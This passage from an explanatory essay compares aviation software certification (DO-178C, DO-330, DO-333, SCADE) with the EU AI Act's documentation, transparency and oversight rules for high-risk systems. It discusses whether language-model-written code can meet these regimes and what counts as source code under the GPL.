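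DO-178C also contains something close to a readability constraint. Each team must adopt a coding standard that covers matters such as indentation, names and the complexity of expressions, and at levels A to C the code must follow it. But the team sets its own limits, and automatic tools can do some of the checking. No rule requires that a reader be able to explain why an algorithm works. The weekday function, with its unexplained month offsets, could probably pass if a requirement listed the offsets.

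### When machine code doesn't match the source

Reviewing source code is useful only if the compiled program behaves as the source specifies. Compilers sometimes add operations that don't appear in the source. For example, a compiler may turn a simple assignment that copies a large block of data into a call to a library function. It may also add a branch for a case not written in the source.

This matters for structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The tests could cover every branch in the source without running the one the compiler added. Rapita Systems' *Coverage vs. Correctness* quotes official guidance that teams who measure coverage on level A source code must establish whether the machine code is directly traceable to it. If some of the machine code isn't traceable, they must verify that code separately. This duty applies only at level A.

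Tools can do this, so people don't have to read machine code line by line. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe a tool they developed for an Airbus control system, which analyses whether machine code traces back to its source. Certification authorities have accepted the tool's workflow for level A, which covers the most critical software. So even at that level, regulators care more about whether every instruction has been accounted for than whether a person has read it.

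### Code generators that regulators trust

A team can skip reviewing source code if a qualified tool wrote it. DO-330, a companion standard, sets out how to qualify a tool, and the amount of evidence required depends on the harm the tool could do. A generator that writes level A code that nobody will check needs about as much evidence as level A software. A tool that only checks code needs much less, because it can miss an error but can't add one.

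SCADE is the best-known example of a qualified generator. Engineers draw the control logic as block diagrams and state machines, in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and the generator translates the diagrams into C code. Its supplier provides the qualification evidence, including requirements for the generator, tests, and records that link the two. Users review the diagrams and test the finished program, but they don't have to review the C code.

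The readability constraint therefore moves from the code to the diagram. This is safer than moving it to a specification in English, as StrongDM did, because a SCADE diagram fully determines what the program does. To change the program's behaviour, an engineer changes the diagram and regenerates the C. The C compiler usually isn't qualified, so the team still has to verify the machine code.

### Proof in place of review and tests

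Another supplement to the standard, DO-333, lets a team use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

The team must write the requirement in a notation with an exact meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the method never reports a false property as proved. If the proof is about the source code, the team also needs evidence that compilation preserves the property. The team must still run some tests on the real hardware.

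DO-333 also addresses weak specifications, such as the incomplete one for sorting. To replace the usual measurement of test coverage with proofs, a team must show that its set of requirements is complete and that the program contains no unintended data flows and no code without a purpose. People still have to judge whether the set is complete, so they have to read the requirements even if they don't read the code.

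### Why a language model can't be a qualified generator

In theory, a team could try to qualify a language model as a generator. At present it would fail for several reasons:

- **The input has no exact meaning.** A SCADE diagram has one correct interpretation, but a request in English may have many.
- **Nobody can trace the model's behaviour to requirements.** The supplier of a generator can show which part of its code implements each translation rule. A language model's weights have no such parts.
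- **Tests of some outputs don't show that others are right.** As with GPU kernels, the team would still have to check each one.
- **Models change quickly.** Each new version would need fresh evidence, and qualification can take longer than a model stays current.

Randomness, which people often mention as the main obstacle, is probably the easiest to remove. A team could keep one version of a model and fix its settings so that it always gave the same answer to the same request, but that answer could still be wrong.

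A team can still use a language model to write flight software. The model needs qualification only if the team wants to skip checks on its output, and DO-178C doesn't require human programmers to be qualified in this way either. The team can verify the model's code as it would a person's, although the shortage of reviewers then becomes a problem again. It could also have the model draw a SCADE diagram for people to review before the qualified generator turns it into C code.

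A more ambitious option is to let the model write the code and have a qualified checker accept or reject it, as Lean does for proofs. The checker would have to check everything the omitted reviews were meant to check.

### What aviation regulators have done about machine learning

When the flight software itself contains a neural network, engineers can trace the code that runs the network to requirements in the normal way, but the network's behaviour comes from weights set during training. They can't point to a low-level requirement that a particular weight be 0.31 instead of 0.32. ACAS X avoided much of this difficulty because its table is fixed data specified in a published standard.

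The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed adding other kinds of evidence. Under what its earlier guidance calls "learning assurance", developers show that the training data are suitable, that they controlled the training process, and that the finished model performs reliably on new cases. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, which builds on that guidance, and invited comments until February 2026. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. The first kind is much easier to assess because the system in service is the same one that engineers tested.

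In July 2026, the EU also strengthened the link between its aviation rules and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends seven articles of the main aviation law to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components. The Commission must do this without interfering with aviation's existing certification system. The Act's requirements therefore apply to aircraft through aviation rules rather than directly.

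### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats two main groups of AI systems as high-risk: those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and those that perform a safety function in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. An ordinary program probably doesn't count as an AI system just because a model wrote it, since the legal definition concerns how the system itself produces its outputs. Most code that agents write is therefore outside these rules.

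Suppose that a company sells a neural network that ranks job applicants. Three articles of the Act matter most here.

Article 11, in the European Commission's current text, requires the company to prepare technical documents before the system goes on sale and keep them up to date. The documents must give the authorities enough clear information to assess whether the system complies. *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include the system's "general logic", its main design choices and the reasons for them, what it is designed to optimise, and signed test reports.

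The company might explain that the network predicts how long each applicant would stay in the job, and why it chose that goal. The documents must also cover "the relevance of the different parameters". This presumably means the main inputs and settings, since explaining the relevance of every weight in a large network would be impossible. The annex doesn't require source code, let alone readable source code.

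Article 13 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that deployers can understand, which state how accurate it is and what could reduce that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help to explain its output.

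Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires comprehensible instructions for use, but doesn't require the network itself to be comprehensible. According to recital 72, deployers should also be able to understand how the system works. Recitals explain the Act's purpose and don't create duties by themselves, but a court could use this one to interpret Article 13 more strictly. Even then, a general explanation might be enough.

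Article 14, also in the European Commission's current text, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The recruiters who use the ranking must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, and avoid relying on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires two people to confirm some results separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and with exceptions for areas such as policing. The two people check the match rather than the program, whereas Amazon's two-person rule applied to changes to code.

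These powers may be of little use if recruiters can't tell which rankings are wrong. A recruiter who sees only scores of 71 and 64 for two applicants has no obvious reason to overrule the system. A readable rule would help, because the recruiter could see that the second applicant lost points for a career break. The article doesn't require such a rule, though, and regular tests, an explanation alongside each score, or a comparison with human decisions might also satisfy it.

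### When authorities can look at the code

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authorities that supervise products on the market have full access to a high-risk system's documents and data where they need them. The Act lets them see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests and audits have proved insufficient or they have tried every other check. Even then, nothing guarantees that they will be able to understand the code.

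The July 2026 amendments may put more pressure on companies to understand their systems. They give the EU's AI Office new powers over certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its inspectors can order the company to explain a system and question staff during an inspection. A team that had never read the code its agents wrote might struggle to answer, although it could ask a model to prepare an explanation. The inspectors would then have to decide whether to trust that explanation.

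### When the rules apply

The same amendments delayed the three articles because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
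| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Nobody therefore knows yet how strictly regulators and courts will interpret phrases such as "sufficiently transparent".

### How the two sets of rules differ

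DO-178C sets requirements for software and for how people develop it. The AI Act's documentation rules do some of this too, but its Articles 13 and 14 cover what users and overseers can know and do.

| Question | DO-178C | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone review the source code? | At levels A to C, unless accepted tools or proofs replace the review | No |
| Must each part of the code have a stated purpose? | At levels A to C | No, only the general logic and main design choices |
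| Must users be able to interpret and override the output? | Other aviation rules cover this | Yes |

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why both kinds of rule are useful. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous, so comparing the code with them would not have exposed the problem. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals didn't explain the software. Article 13 would require that kind of information for a high-risk AI system. On the other hand, users who could override the cabin-pressure warning would have no way of knowing that it was about to switch itself off.

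### What counts as source code when models make the changes

Anyone who distributes a program under the GNU General Public License, one of the main free-software licences, must also make its source code available, defined as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". This definition doesn't mention reading, but it has acted as a readability constraint. A company can't remove the names and comments from its code and pass off the result as the source, because its own programmers would not choose to work on that version.

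This worked because people made the modifications. The licence doesn't specify whose preference counts, and the answer is less clear when only models edit a program:

- If agents edit an unreadable kernel directly, that kernel is arguably its own source code. The distributor could comply by handing it over.
- If people change a specification and agents then rewrite the program, the specification looks more like the source. But a different agent could produce a different program from it, so anyone who wanted to repair the original would also need the code.
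- If models edit a compact version while people read a converted one, as with SimPy, either could be the preferred form.

Neural networks already pose this problem. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, adapted the GNU phrase for AI in 2024. The AI definition requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and detailed information about the training data. Developers can use these materials to modify a network, but they can't read it as they would a program.

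The licence is meant to let users change the software they run. If the only source is code that people can't follow, users will need a capable model to do so. A company that keeps a readable version for its own engineers would still have to share it, but a company whose engineers never look at the code may not have one.
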